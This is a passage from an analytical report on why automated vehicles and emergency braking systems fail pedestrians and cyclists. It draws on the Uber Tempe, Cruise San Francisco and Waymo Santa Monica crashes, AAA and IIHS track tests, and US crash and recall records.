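| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Discarded |
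| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Building up again |
| 0.02 | 63 | – | – | Operator steers, which switches the system off |

The car hit her at 63 km/h (39 mph). It had begun to slow, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

The sensors had therefore detected her early enough for the car to stop. At 4.2 seconds before impact, after a second of lidar detections, the car was about 80 m from where it hit her. At 72 km/h, it needed about 42 m to stop, even within the gentle braking limits described below.

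Discarding the history explains much of the failure, but probably not all of it. The software classified her continuously as a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, which gave it about a second of new history. It still predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane, like a cyclist riding with the traffic. The goal it assigned to bicycles seems to have outweighed her sideways movement. Even a correct classification might not have helped, because the software did not assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that they would cross only from their observed speed, and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

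Because the software assumed that "other" objects were stationary, at 1.5 seconds it planned to steer round her on the right, the side she was walking towards. That plan became impossible 0.3 seconds later.

### One second without braking

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, held back the brakes for one second. Uber had programmed this delay for emergencies, which it defined as situations where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and calculate another path, or the operator time to take over. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB it had feared that, without the delay, false alarms would send the car into unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

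After the second had passed, the car would brake up to its limits if that could still prevent the collision. If braking could not prevent it, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what this cost. At 1.2 seconds the car was moving at 19.3 m/s and was about 22 m from the point of impact. To stop in that distance it had to decelerate at

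a = v²/2d = 19.3²/(2 × 22) ≈ 8.5 m/s²

That was above Uber's limit of 7 m/s² but below the roughly 9 m/s² that Tempe police found the vehicle could achieve on that road. Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 29 km/h. But Uber also limited how fast braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than it had left. With both limits in place, the impact speed would still have been about 56 km/h even if the car had started braking at once, so removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved little.

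The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking might have done better, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its emergency braking with 20 variations of the woman's movement. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h). Because the simulation assumed ideal sensors, it shows what earlier and firmer braking could achieve, but not how reliably that Volvo would have detected her at night.

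The safety operator was the remaining safeguard, but she had been looking down towards her phone and began to steer only 0.02 seconds before impact.

### What Uber reported changing

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with software that kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second suppression, let the car brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable, and raised the limit on the build-up of braking from 5 to 20 m/s³. On the estimate above, if the car had braked at 1.2 seconds, the faster build-up would have reduced the impact speed from 56 to about 38 km/h. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and then left the Volvo's emergency braking on. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber had planned some of these changes before the crash.

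Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. The company reported that the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 m, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This was Uber's own simulation of a crash whose details it already knew. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the suppression, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h) on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Those tests are weak evidence about false alarms at the 45 mph it had allowed in Tempe.

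### Cyclists and prediction

Someone pushing a bicycle has a bicycle's outline but moves like a pedestrian, so software that predicts movement from an object's class is likely to get either the class or the movement wrong. Cyclists are also hard to predict because they may use the road, a cycle lane or the pavement, sometimes against the traffic, and can dismount and become pedestrians. A car's width and the lane markings limit where it is likely to go, whereas a cyclist fits through more gaps and can swing out round a parked van without entering another lane on the map.

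Cyclists also travel farther than pedestrians while the software is using an outdated prediction. Suppose it predicts that a cyclist riding at 5 m/s (18 km/h) will go straight for three seconds, but she turns left after one. At the end of the three seconds, she is 10 m short of the predicted position and 10 m to the side, an error of 14 m. For a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s who made the same turn, the error would be 4 m. Even a 15-degree change of direction at 5 m/s moves the cyclist sideways at 1.3 m/s, so she could enter the car's path from just outside it in about a second.

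Researchers usually measure prediction in metres. The average displacement error is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions over the period of the forecast:

ADE = (1/T) Σ |p̂ₜ − pₜ|

Here T is the number of moments compared, p̂ₜ is the predicted position at moment t and pₜ is the actual one. The final displacement error uses only the last moment. Many benchmarks let the software submit several possible paths and score only the best one. A forecast can therefore score well if just one of its paths is right, but the car still has to decide how much weight to give each path.

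Comparing these errors between classes can be misleading. Errors for pedestrians tend to be small because pedestrians move slowly, but half a metre can determine whether a person at the kerb is in the car's path. An average also hides the rare turns that matter most. If 95 cyclists in 100 ride straight on with a final error of 0.5 m and five turn with an error of 14 m, the average is only about 1.2 m.

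### When a cyclist goes behind a bus

Because of occlusion, a tracker's designers must decide how long it keeps an object it can no longer detect. A cyclist riding at 5 m/s along the far side of a stationary 12 m bus is hidden for about 2.4 seconds, or 24 images at ten a second.

If the tracker deletes any track that has gone a second without a detection, the car stops allowing for the cyclist 1.4 seconds before she reappears. The tracker then treats her as a new object. Confirming the new track takes three detections, or about 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 4 m. Estimating her speed reliably takes longer still. The result is similar to a class change in Uber's old software, because the car no longer has a history of her movement.

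Keeping the track for three seconds works well if the cyclist rides on steadily. An error of 0.28 m/s in her speed grows to only 0.7 m by the time she emerges, so the tracker can match the new detection to the old track. But if she brakes at 2 m/s² behind the bus, she will be almost 6 m short of the predicted position. A tracker that matches only within 2 m would then keep the old track in the wrong place and start a new one when she appears. If the limit is widened to 6 m, the tracker might match her track to a pedestrian who steps out from behind the same bus, giving the pedestrian a bicycle's class and speed.

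A better rule takes account of why the detections stopped. A lack of detections is good evidence that the track is false or has drifted if the car has a clear view of the predicted position, but it is almost no evidence about whether the cyclist is still there if a bus blocks that view. A tracker that checks the line of sight can therefore keep tracking hidden cyclists for longer without keeping every false track. As time passes, it also needs to enlarge the area where the cyclist might be, and the planning software has to slow the car for that area. The car will therefore sometimes slow needlessly for cyclists who have stopped or turned away.

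### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

A driverless taxi operated by Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary, lost track of a pedestrian after another car had hit her. The taxi then struck her, stopped, and drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) published a partly redacted technical review by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the review's timelines and disputes some of its emphasis.

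The taxi had tracked the woman for half a minute before the collisions and had classified her correctly. She entered a crosswalk against the signal as the taxi and a Nissan in the lane to its left pulled away from a green light. The taxi's software predicted that she would clear its lane in time, and she did. The taxi accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h while she crossed. Koopman notes that accelerating may have broken a Californian rule on slowing for pedestrians in crosswalks. She then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

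Nearly five seconds before the taxi hit the woman, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the software checked those paths only for conflicts with the taxi's route and did not consider that the Nissan might hit her. The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h, 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, and she tumbled onto its bonnet and roof. Within a second, her shape and motion no longer matched those expected of a pedestrian, and the taxi was classifying and tracking her only intermittently.

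The pedestrian landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, 6.5 m from the point of impact. The taxi commanded braking only 0.25 seconds before impact and struck her at about 30 km/h. By then it was no longer tracking her as a pedestrian and was braking for an unidentified object in the space ahead. Koopman thinks the system did well to treat an unknown object as a possible vulnerable road user. Uber's software in Tempe had treated unknown objects as stationary and responded only if they lay directly in the car's path.

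Exponent calculated that a braking command at 0.78 seconds would have avoided contact. That left no time for recognising the woman, and Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. The Nissan's collision with her was an earlier warning and deserves more weight. When it happened, the taxi was moving at 28 km/h and was more than 20 m from the eventual point of impact. With a one-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², it would have stopped in about 12 m. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's statement that the taxi's collision might have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan's. Koopman's criticism that the software failed to recognise a dangerous situation developing beside the taxi is better supported.

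### How the taxi came to move again

After detecting the impact, the software had to classify the collision, and it used its most recent tracks to locate the object it had hit. The woman was low on the ground and so close that the taxi's own body hid all of her from its lidar except a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The system therefore classified the collision as an impact on the taxi's side.

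The taxi should have made an emergency stop and stayed put after a frontal collision with a person, but a side collision called only for pulling over in the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. The taxi came to rest 1.78 seconds after impact, set off again a twentieth of a second later, and dragged the woman about 6 m, reaching 12 km/h.

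Her lower legs were visible to the left-hand camera throughout. The system briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. The car finally stopped because her body's resistance made a wheel slip, which led the software to register a fault in the vehicle's movement. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 30 m (100 feet).

The car made this second movement because Cruise's collision software got the pedestrian's location wrong. The intermittent classification before the impact was not the cause, since the software treated every object other than a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. Exponent found no hardware failure or software malfunction that could have contributed to the crash, but accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

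According to NHTSA, Cruise filed a recall in November 2023 for software in 950 vehicles. The company said that after some collisions its vehicles might try to pull over when they should stay still, for example if they had hit a pedestrian lying low in their path.

Koopman argues that when the taxi lost track of a pedestrian who had probably just been struck, it should have stayed stopped until remote staff allowed it to move. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the taxi's video and sound within five seconds of the impact, but by then the taxi was already pulling over.

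## How failures repeat in track tests

The crashes in Tempe and San Francisco happened in circumstances that may never recur exactly. On a test track, researchers can stage the same encounter repeatedly to find out whether a car fails to detect a person every time, sometimes or never. Two American organisations have published results from such tests: the American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motor clubs, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers.

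### A typical crossing test

AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) uses a dummy 1.8 m tall with moving legs as the pedestrian, standing on a low robotic platform. A car approaches at 40 km/h (25 mph) on a straight, dry track. The dummy starts 4 m from the centre of the car's path, speeds up over the first metre and then crosses at 5 km/h, a walking pace. The crossing is timed so that the middle of the bumper hits the dummy unless the car slows down. If the dummy accelerates steadily, it sets off about 3.6 seconds before impact, when the car is 40 m away. At night, the car's low beams are the only lighting.

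The driver holds the speed until the car gives a collision warning, then releases the accelerator within half a second, without braking or steering. AAA repeats any run in which the car strays more than 1.6 km/h from its target speed or the dummy strays more than 10 cm from its path. Each car makes at least five valid runs in each condition.

AAA records whether the car warned the driver, when it braked and how fast it was going if it hit the dummy, but sets no pass mark. IIHS converts its results into ratings of superior, advanced, basic or no credit.

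A crossing test of this kind is a test of automatic emergency braking. In a test of partial automation, the driver switches the system on and then does not intervene. Emergency braking usually stays on too, so researchers also have to determine which system braked.

### Emergency braking in 2019

AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019) tested four saloon cars from the 2019 model year. The table shows the number of collisions out of the total runs, and a dash means that AAA did not run the test.

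| Test | Chevrolet Malibu | Honda Accord | Tesla Model 3 | Toyota Camry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing by day, 20 mph (32 km/h) | 5/5 | 2/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Adult crossing by day, 30 mph (48 km/h) | 1/1 | 3/5 | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Child from between parked cars, 20 mph | 5/5 | 3/5 | 5/5 | 4/4 |
| Child from between parked cars, 30 mph | 5/5 | 5/5 | – | – |
| Adult crossing just after a right turn, 15 mph (24 km/h) | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |
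| Two adults at the roadside, 20 mph | 5/5 | 4/5 | 5/5 | 2/5 |
| Two adults at the roadside, 30 mph | 5/5 | 4/5 | – | 5/5 |
| Adult crossing at night, 25 mph (40 km/h) | 4/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 |

The Camry's results show that a good result in one test may be a poor guide to another. At 20 mph, with an adult dummy crossing in daylight, the car stopped about 1.4 m short on average and never hit the dummy. In its only run at 30 mph, it gave no warning and did not brake. To limit damage to the cars and dummies, AAA repeated a crossing test at 30 mph only if the car had slowed by at least 5 mph before impact in the first run.

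As in Tempe, some failures came after detection. The Model 3 warned of the two adult dummies at the roadside an average of 4.2 seconds before impact, yet it hit the nearer one at full speed in all five runs. The Malibu warned of the crossing adult dummy about two seconds before impact at 20 mph but never braked appreciably.

In the right-turn test, no car braked in any of 20 runs. AAA concluded that the systems were not designed to react to pedestrians while the car was following a curve. No car warned or braked in any of the 16 night runs.

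### Cyclists and partial automation in 2022

In AAA's *Evaluation of Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2022), drivers switched on partial automation in three cars and let the cars approach the adult cyclist dummy that Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, uses in its tests.

| Test | Hyundai Santa Fe (2021) | Subaru Forester (2021) | Tesla Model 3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist riding ahead | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
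| Cyclist crossing | 0/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |

In the first test, each car travelled at 72 km/h (45 mph) towards a cyclist riding at 24 km/h near the right-hand edge of the same lane. All three cars slowed down in every run, but the Santa Fe came close to a collision. Its display showed the cyclist from 90 m away in one run but only from 25 m in another. In the 25 m run, emergency braking slowed the car to the cyclist's speed only when its front was level with the middle of the bicycle, 8 cm to the side. The car would have hit a rider slightly farther from the edge of the lane.

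The same Santa Fe detected a slow dummy car from 113 to 118 m away in all five runs. The speeds differed from those in the cyclist test, but the much wider spread in detection distances for the cyclist supports AAA's view that cyclists were harder to detect consistently.

In the crossing test, the cars drove at 40 km/h and a cyclist dummy came from the right at 15 km/h. Emergency braking, rather than the partial automation, prevented all ten possible collisions involving the Santa Fe and the Model 3. The Model 3 missed the dummy by only 9 to 68 cm.

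The Forester hit the cyclist in all five runs, without any warning or automatic braking. AAA disqualified two of the runs because the driver had touched the brake half a second or less before impact, but still counted them in the total. After the first collision, the researchers tested the Forester's emergency braking on a stationary dummy car and found that it worked.

AAA's key findings give the combined result as 5 collisions in 15 runs. That suggests that a car of this kind misses one crossing cyclist in three, which was not true of any car tested. If five collisions had fallen at random among the 15 runs, the chance of all five involving the same car would have been

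3 / C(15, 5) = 3 / 3,003 ≈ 0.1%

where C(15, 5) is the number of ways to choose five runs out of 15. The combined rate therefore makes a failure that repeated every time in one car look like an occasional failure in all three. It also depends on which cars AAA happened to choose. Replacing the Forester with another Model 3 might have brought it down to zero.

### Night and high-visibility clothing in 2025

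AAA later tested newer versions of the four saloons it had tested in 2019. *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), a short summary of the results, says that the cars avoided 60% of collisions at night, compared with none in 2019. The full report gives the results for each car at 40 km/h. In the table, "high-visibility" means a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, of the type road workers and emergency crews wear.

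| Collisions out of runs | Day, ordinary clothing | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 0/5 | 0/5 | 3/5 | 5/5 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 0/5 | 0/5 | 4/5 | 2/5 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0/5 |
| All four | 2/20 | 1/20 | 8/20 | 7/20 |

In the night tests with the dummy in ordinary clothing, the car hit it in eight of 20 runs. In three of those collisions, the car neither gave a warning nor braked. In the other five, it braked too late and hit the dummy at between 11 and 35 km/h. Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) reported that the systems failed to detect the dummy about 40% of the time after dark, but that figure is the collision rate and includes the five runs in which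 the car braked.

Small differences in braking had large effects. In two of the Malibu's night runs, the brakes came on almost 9 m from the dummy. In one, the car braked at up to 1.03 g (about 10 m/s²) and stopped 1.2 m short. In the other, it braked at only up to 0.69 g and hit the dummy at 35 km/h.

Many of the warnings also came too late to help a driver. Research that AAA cited in 2019 suggests that a distracted driver takes 0.75 to 1.15 seconds to lift a foot from the accelerator after a warning, and another half-second to brake. Even braking at 1 g, a car traveling at 40 km/h needs another 6.3 m to stop, a distance it would cover in 0.57 seconds at its original speed. The driver therefore needs a warning 1.8 to 2.2 seconds before impact. At night, with the dummy in ordinary clothing, the Camry gave 1.9 to 2.2 seconds of warning and the Model 3 gave 2.1 to 2.5. The Malibu gave at most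 1.3 seconds and the Accord less than one, so in those cars the automatic braking alone had to prevent the collision.

The Model 3's daytime results depended partly on the test driver. With the dummy in ordinary clothing, the car gave a warning in every run but never applied emergency braking. It slowed only because the driver released the accelerator, which makes an electric car's motor act as a weak brake, in this case slowing the car at up to 0.2 g. The car still avoided hitting the dummy in three of the five runs. At 0.2 g, a car needs about 31 m to stop from 40 km/h, and the warnings in those runs came at 25 to 27 m. The dummy had therefore probably walked almost out of the car's path by the time the car reached it. If the driver had ignored the warning and kept a foot on the accelerator, the dummy would not have had that extra time.

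IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) had already warned that clothes meant to make pedestrians more visible to drivers may hide them from emergency braking systems. The institute's president, David Harkey, called this "untenable" and said some carmakers needed to adjust their systems. According to AAA, the study did not specifically cover the full outfit of shirt and trousers that AAA's dummy wore.

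AAA's results for the high-visibility outfit differed greatly between cars. At night, the Accord warned and braked in three of five runs when the dummy wore ordinary clothing, but in none when it wore the high-visibility outfit. The Malibu and the Model 3 each had fewer collisions with the high-visibility outfit. The four cars together hit the dummy in 7 of 20 runs when it wore that outfit and 8 of 20 when it wore ordinary clothing, so a combined rate alone would not show the Accord's failure.

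Reflective strips might return so much headlamp light that they saturate parts of a camera image, or they might break up the outline that the software has learned to recognise. AAA's test did not examine the cause. A road worker cannot tell which kind of car is approaching, so the clothing is still worth wearing to help human drivers see them, but it does not guarantee that an automatic system will brake.

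### What five runs can show

If a car has a true failure rate of p in a given test, and the runs are independent, the chance of no collision in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the p for which that chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five runs, this gives an upper limit of 45%. A car that hit the dummy in almost half of all encounters would have about one chance in 20 of avoiding it five times in a row. The Camry's five clean runs at night, with the dummy in ordinary clothing, therefore do not establish that the car is reliable. Its 20 clean runs across all four conditions would lower the limit to 14%, but only if the failure rate was the same in each condition. Showing that a car fails less than 1% of the time would take 299 runs without a collision.

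The same calculation works in reverse for the Forester. The car collided in all five runs, so its true failure rate in that test was at least 55%, at 95% confidence. Counting only the three valid runs, the lower limit is 37%, which would still be a serious weakness. A few runs can therefore reveal a serious weakness far more easily than they can rule one out.

Comparisons between conditions are even weaker evidence. At night, the Accord had three collisions in five runs with ordinary clothing and five in five with high-visibility clothing. If clothing made no difference, eight collisions in ten runs would split at least that unevenly 44% of the time. The warnings are somewhat better evidence, because all three came with ordinary clothing, and three warnings would all fall in the same clothing condition only about 17% of the time by chance. AAA's finding for the Accord is more believable because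 IIHS had found a similar problem, but five runs per condition are too few to prove it.

The improvement since 2019 is clearer in the Camry than in the Malibu. The Camry collided in all four night runs in 2019 and in none of the five later ones, a difference that would occur less than 1% of the time if nothing had changed. The Malibu collided in all four night runs in 2019 and in four of the five later ones. It now usually brakes before impact, which it did not do in 2019, but these runs do not show that it avoids more collisions.

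All these calculations assume that runs are independent, which is doubtful on a track, where the same car meets the same dummy in the same clothes against the same background. If one of these causes an error, the error may recur in every run, even though a different coat or background would have produced a different result. Repeating the test would measure that one encounter more precisely, but testers also need to vary the person, clothing, speed and surroundings.

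### What a rating covers

IIHS's *New ratings address pedestrian crashes* (2019) reports that nine of 11 small SUVs earned an advanced or superior rating for pedestrian braking. The 2019 Forester was rated superior, but a 2021 Forester hit AAA's crossing cyclist dummy in every run. These results are compatible because IIHS had tested braking for pedestrians, and AAA's bicycle had a different shape and crossed three times as fast as its walking dummy.

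IIHS later added a night test, in which cars approach the dummy with low beams and with high beams. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* lists the 2022 Camry as superior and the 2022 Accord as advanced. Newer versions of the two cars ranked in the same order in AAA's tests, but the Accord still hit a dummy in ordinary clothing in three of five night runs. AAA tested different model years and used only low beams, which light less of the road ahead. Even so, a buyer should not take "advanced" to mean that a car will usually stop for a pedestrian on an unlit road.

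The 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E also earned a superior rating at night. The same model later hit stationary cars in the two fatal crashes that the NTSB investigated, but the night test used a pedestrian dummy and was not designed to predict how the car would respond to stationary cars.

### Objections to the tests

*Aaa study automatic emergency braking pedestrian detection* (2019), a copy of an article from The Verge, reports how carmakers responded to AAA's 2019 results. General Motors said its safety features were designed for "real-world crash conditions", while Honda acknowledged some limitations. Toyota would not comment on AAA's overall message but pointed out that the Camry had stopped every time in one of the tests. The Camry did so for the adult dummy crossing by day at 20 mph, but it hit the child dummy in all four runs and the adult dummy in all four night runs.

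AAA based its tests on common crashes. Earlier research had found that pedestrian collisions most often involve a car going straight and a person crossing, followed by a car turning right. AAA acknowledged that the owner's manuals warned of many of the conditions it tested, including darkness, and that a child stepping out between parked cars would challenge even an attentive driver. It tested them anyway because drivers can reasonably expect to meet such situations and may need the system most at night.

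The replies to the 2022 tests were less specific. According to Claims Journal (2022), Subaru was still studying AAA's method and said it had improved its system for the 2022 Forester. Hyundai was reviewing the findings, and Tesla did not reply. AAA's result would apply only to older Subarus if those changes fixed the problem, but Subaru offered no test with a crossing cyclist to show that they did.

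A more general objection is that the tests use dummies instead of real people. Manufacturers design the dummies to look like pedestrians and cyclists to cameras, radar and infrared sensors, and even to reproduce the changes in radar frequency that swinging legs or turning wheels cause. Some cars stopped for the dummies every time, so those dummies were detectable. But another car's software may recognise real people better than dummies, in which case the test would make that car look worse than it is. The test could also make a car look better than it is, because carmakers know which dummies the testers use and can tune their software to them.

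The track generally makes the task easier for the cars. AAA used dry, straight roads with little or no other traffic for most of its tests, had dealers calibrate the sensors on most of the cars in the later tests, and kept speeds low partly to protect the dummies. It expected the cars to do worse with crossing cyclists at higher speeds because they would have less time to respond. Collision rates from these tests therefore can't be used to estimate how often the cars hit people on public roads, which requires crash records.

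### The US requirement

The US rule on automatic emergency braking requires cars to avoid hitting pedestrian dummies in daylight and in darkness. The compliance date is still September 2029, but litigation and the government freeze make it uncertain.

AAA tested four cars in 2025, at just 25 mph, and only the Camry avoided the dummy in every night run. The results suggest that a working night requirement would force changes to some recent models, though AAA did not run the government's own test. The rule requires no test with a cyclist, so a car could comply and still fail as the Forester did.

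## What crash reports, recalls and test logs show

Evidence from public roads comes from records that companies, regulators and insurers keep for their own purposes, rather than from tests repeated with the same dummy to see whether the car fails again. Each kind of record leaves out failures that another might include.

### What gets into each record

| Record | What puts an event in it | What it leaves out |
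|---|---|---|
| US mandatory crash report | A crash with the automation in use within the last 30 seconds | Near misses and total mileage |
| Federal defect investigation | Signs of a possible safety defect | Failures that nobody reported or filmed |
| Recall report | A decision that a defect needs fixing | Any independent check of the company's explanation |
| Insurance claim | Somebody asks for money | What the perception system detected |
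| California disengagement report | Automation switched off during a test, for a failure or for safety | Failures that did not lead anyone to switch it off |

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes involving partial automation or automated driving systems, including those that involve a vulnerable road user. The order does not apply when a person is driving and automatic emergency braking fails to detect a pedestrian. The reports do not include total mileage, so they cannot show whether a company with twice as many crashes as its rival drove more than twice as far.

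An automated car can be involved in a crash that injures a pedestrian without having hit the pedestrian. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) describes such a case in Los Angeles. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, said that another car struck a pedestrian who was pushing a cart across the street, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit the Waymo. Anyone counting Waymo crashes with injured pedestrians has to read the crash descriptions to separate such cases from failures to detect a pedestrian.

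Defect investigations can identify dangerous behaviour that did not end in a crash. NHTSA usually begins with a preliminary evaluation and may upgrade it to an engineering analysis. If a company has already recalled the product, the agency can open a recall query to check whether the remedy worked. It can demand internal data at each stage, but the public may see only part of what the company hands over.

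Insurance claims include minor collisions that nobody reports to the police or a regulator. But they arrive late, depend on who was at fault, and omit collisions where the cyclist rides home without filing a claim.

California's disengagement reports come from companies that test under a state permit. The state defines a disengagement as a case where the automation switches off because of a failure in the technology, or where the operator has to take control at once for safety. For each one, the company gives the date, the type of road, who or what ended the automated driving, and a short description of the cause in its own words. If an operator brakes for a cyclist, one company might code the cause as a perception error, another as an unwanted manoeuvre and a third as a precaution. The operator may also have braked before it was clear whether the system had detected the cyclist. A low number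 of disengagements per mile can therefore reflect good software, easy roads or operators who wait longer to intervene. The reports do not cover privately owned cars with partial automation, such as Teslas running FSD.

### Why an outcome does not identify the failure

Investigators need more than witness accounts to find out what went wrong inside an automated vehicle that hit a pedestrian. They need to know when the person came into the sensors' view, when the system first reported the person, when it predicted that the person would enter the vehicle's path, and when it commanded the brakes.

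If the person was in view for two seconds before the system reported them, the perception system missed them for those two seconds. If they came out from behind a van and the system reported them a tenth of a second later, it detected them correctly, but too late for the car to stop. The van caused the delay, and a better detector would have saved almost no time. If the system reported them in good time and the car drove on, the fault lies in prediction or planning. The NTSB had these times for the Tempe crash, so it could rule out a simple failure to detect the woman. Crash reports and insurance claims seldom include these times.

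### Santa Monica, 23 January 2026

At about 8:30 on a clear, dry morning, a Waymo with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the car and a school camera. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked, struck her near its right headlight and stopped almost at once. She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

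Waymo said its system detected the child "as soon as they began to emerge" from behind the stopped vehicle, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that the car slowed to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. Waymo also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h).

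If Waymo's account is right, the vehicle detected the person correctly, but late. The NTSB's preliminary account confirms where the person was hidden from view, the vehicle's initial speed and the braking. It doesn't give the time of detection or the speed at impact, so Waymo is still the only source for those two facts.

The comparison with a human driver comes down to a small difference in reaction time. Under steady braking at a rate a, a car that slows from speed v₀ to v₁ covers

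s = (v₀² − v₁²)/2a

A car braking at 7 m/s² needs 3.6 m to slow from 17 to 6 mph and 1.3 m to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The human driver in the model therefore travelled 2.3 m farther before braking, which takes 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. Software could plausibly react that much sooner than an attentive person. The difference matters to the child, because an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

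But the comparison appears to start both drivers at 17 mph, and whether that was a sensible speed is the main point in dispute. By the same formula, the square of the car's speed fell by 17² − 6² = 253 (in mph²) before it reached her, and stopping from 15 mph requires a drop of only 15² = 225. If the car had been doing 15 mph when she came into view, the same braking would therefore have stopped it just short of her. This holds for any braking rate and reaction time, as long as they were the same in both cases, but it depends on Waymo's figure for the impact speed.

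A careful human could also have made up for slower reactions by driving more slowly. Suppose the Waymo needed 0.3 seconds to begin braking and the human in the model needed 0.6. On those assumptions, the child came into view 5.9 m ahead, and a human driving at 12 mph would have needed about 5.3 m to react and stop.

The NTSB places the crash in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a zone with a 15 mph limit. The published facts do not establish whether the car was speeding moments earlier, though Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that it probably was. The car had just turned left from a stop sign, and it could have gone from 15 to 17 mph in the 6 m or so after leaving the 15 mph zone by accelerating at about 1 m/s², an ordinary rate for a car pulling away.

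A speed of 17 mph could have been too fast even if it was below the limit. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an evaluation of whether the car used appropriate caution, given the school drop-off, the other children nearby, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles. These were all signs that a child might step out before any sensor could detect her. If the car should have slowed for them, its error was in planning, before the girl appeared, and better detection would not have corrected it.

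Waymo told NHTSA about the collision the same day and filed the mandatory report five days later, when the agency opened its evaluation.

### Passing stopped school buses

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. During the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses in Atlanta, Georgia, and Austin, Texas. In the fault Waymo described, the car recognised the bus and began to yield, then made a wrong decision. These cases differ from those in which a car misses a pedestrian, but they matter for pedestrian safety because children cross the road in front of these buses. They also show that a dangerous behaviour can recur after a company has installed a fix.

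NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) began with a media report, rather than a crash report, of one event in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car came out of a side street and stopped beside the bus. It then steered around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing the extended stop arm and coming near students who were getting off. NHTSA judged that earlier incidents were likely, partly because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

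Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted by the company on 10 December. Its cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that change, the system sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car moved off to clear the road. Waymo said that the cars' sensors and ability to avoid people remained fully functional, and that no collisions had occurred.

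The company installed new software between 5 and 17 November, before it filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November.

The school districts' counts do not match that period exactly. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta since May. Any that happened before the August release must have had another cause. In Austin, the school district had documented 19 cases by 20 November. It said five of them happened in November after Waymo's updates, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). Waymo was updating its fleet in stages until 17 November, so some of the cars in those five cases may still have had the old software.

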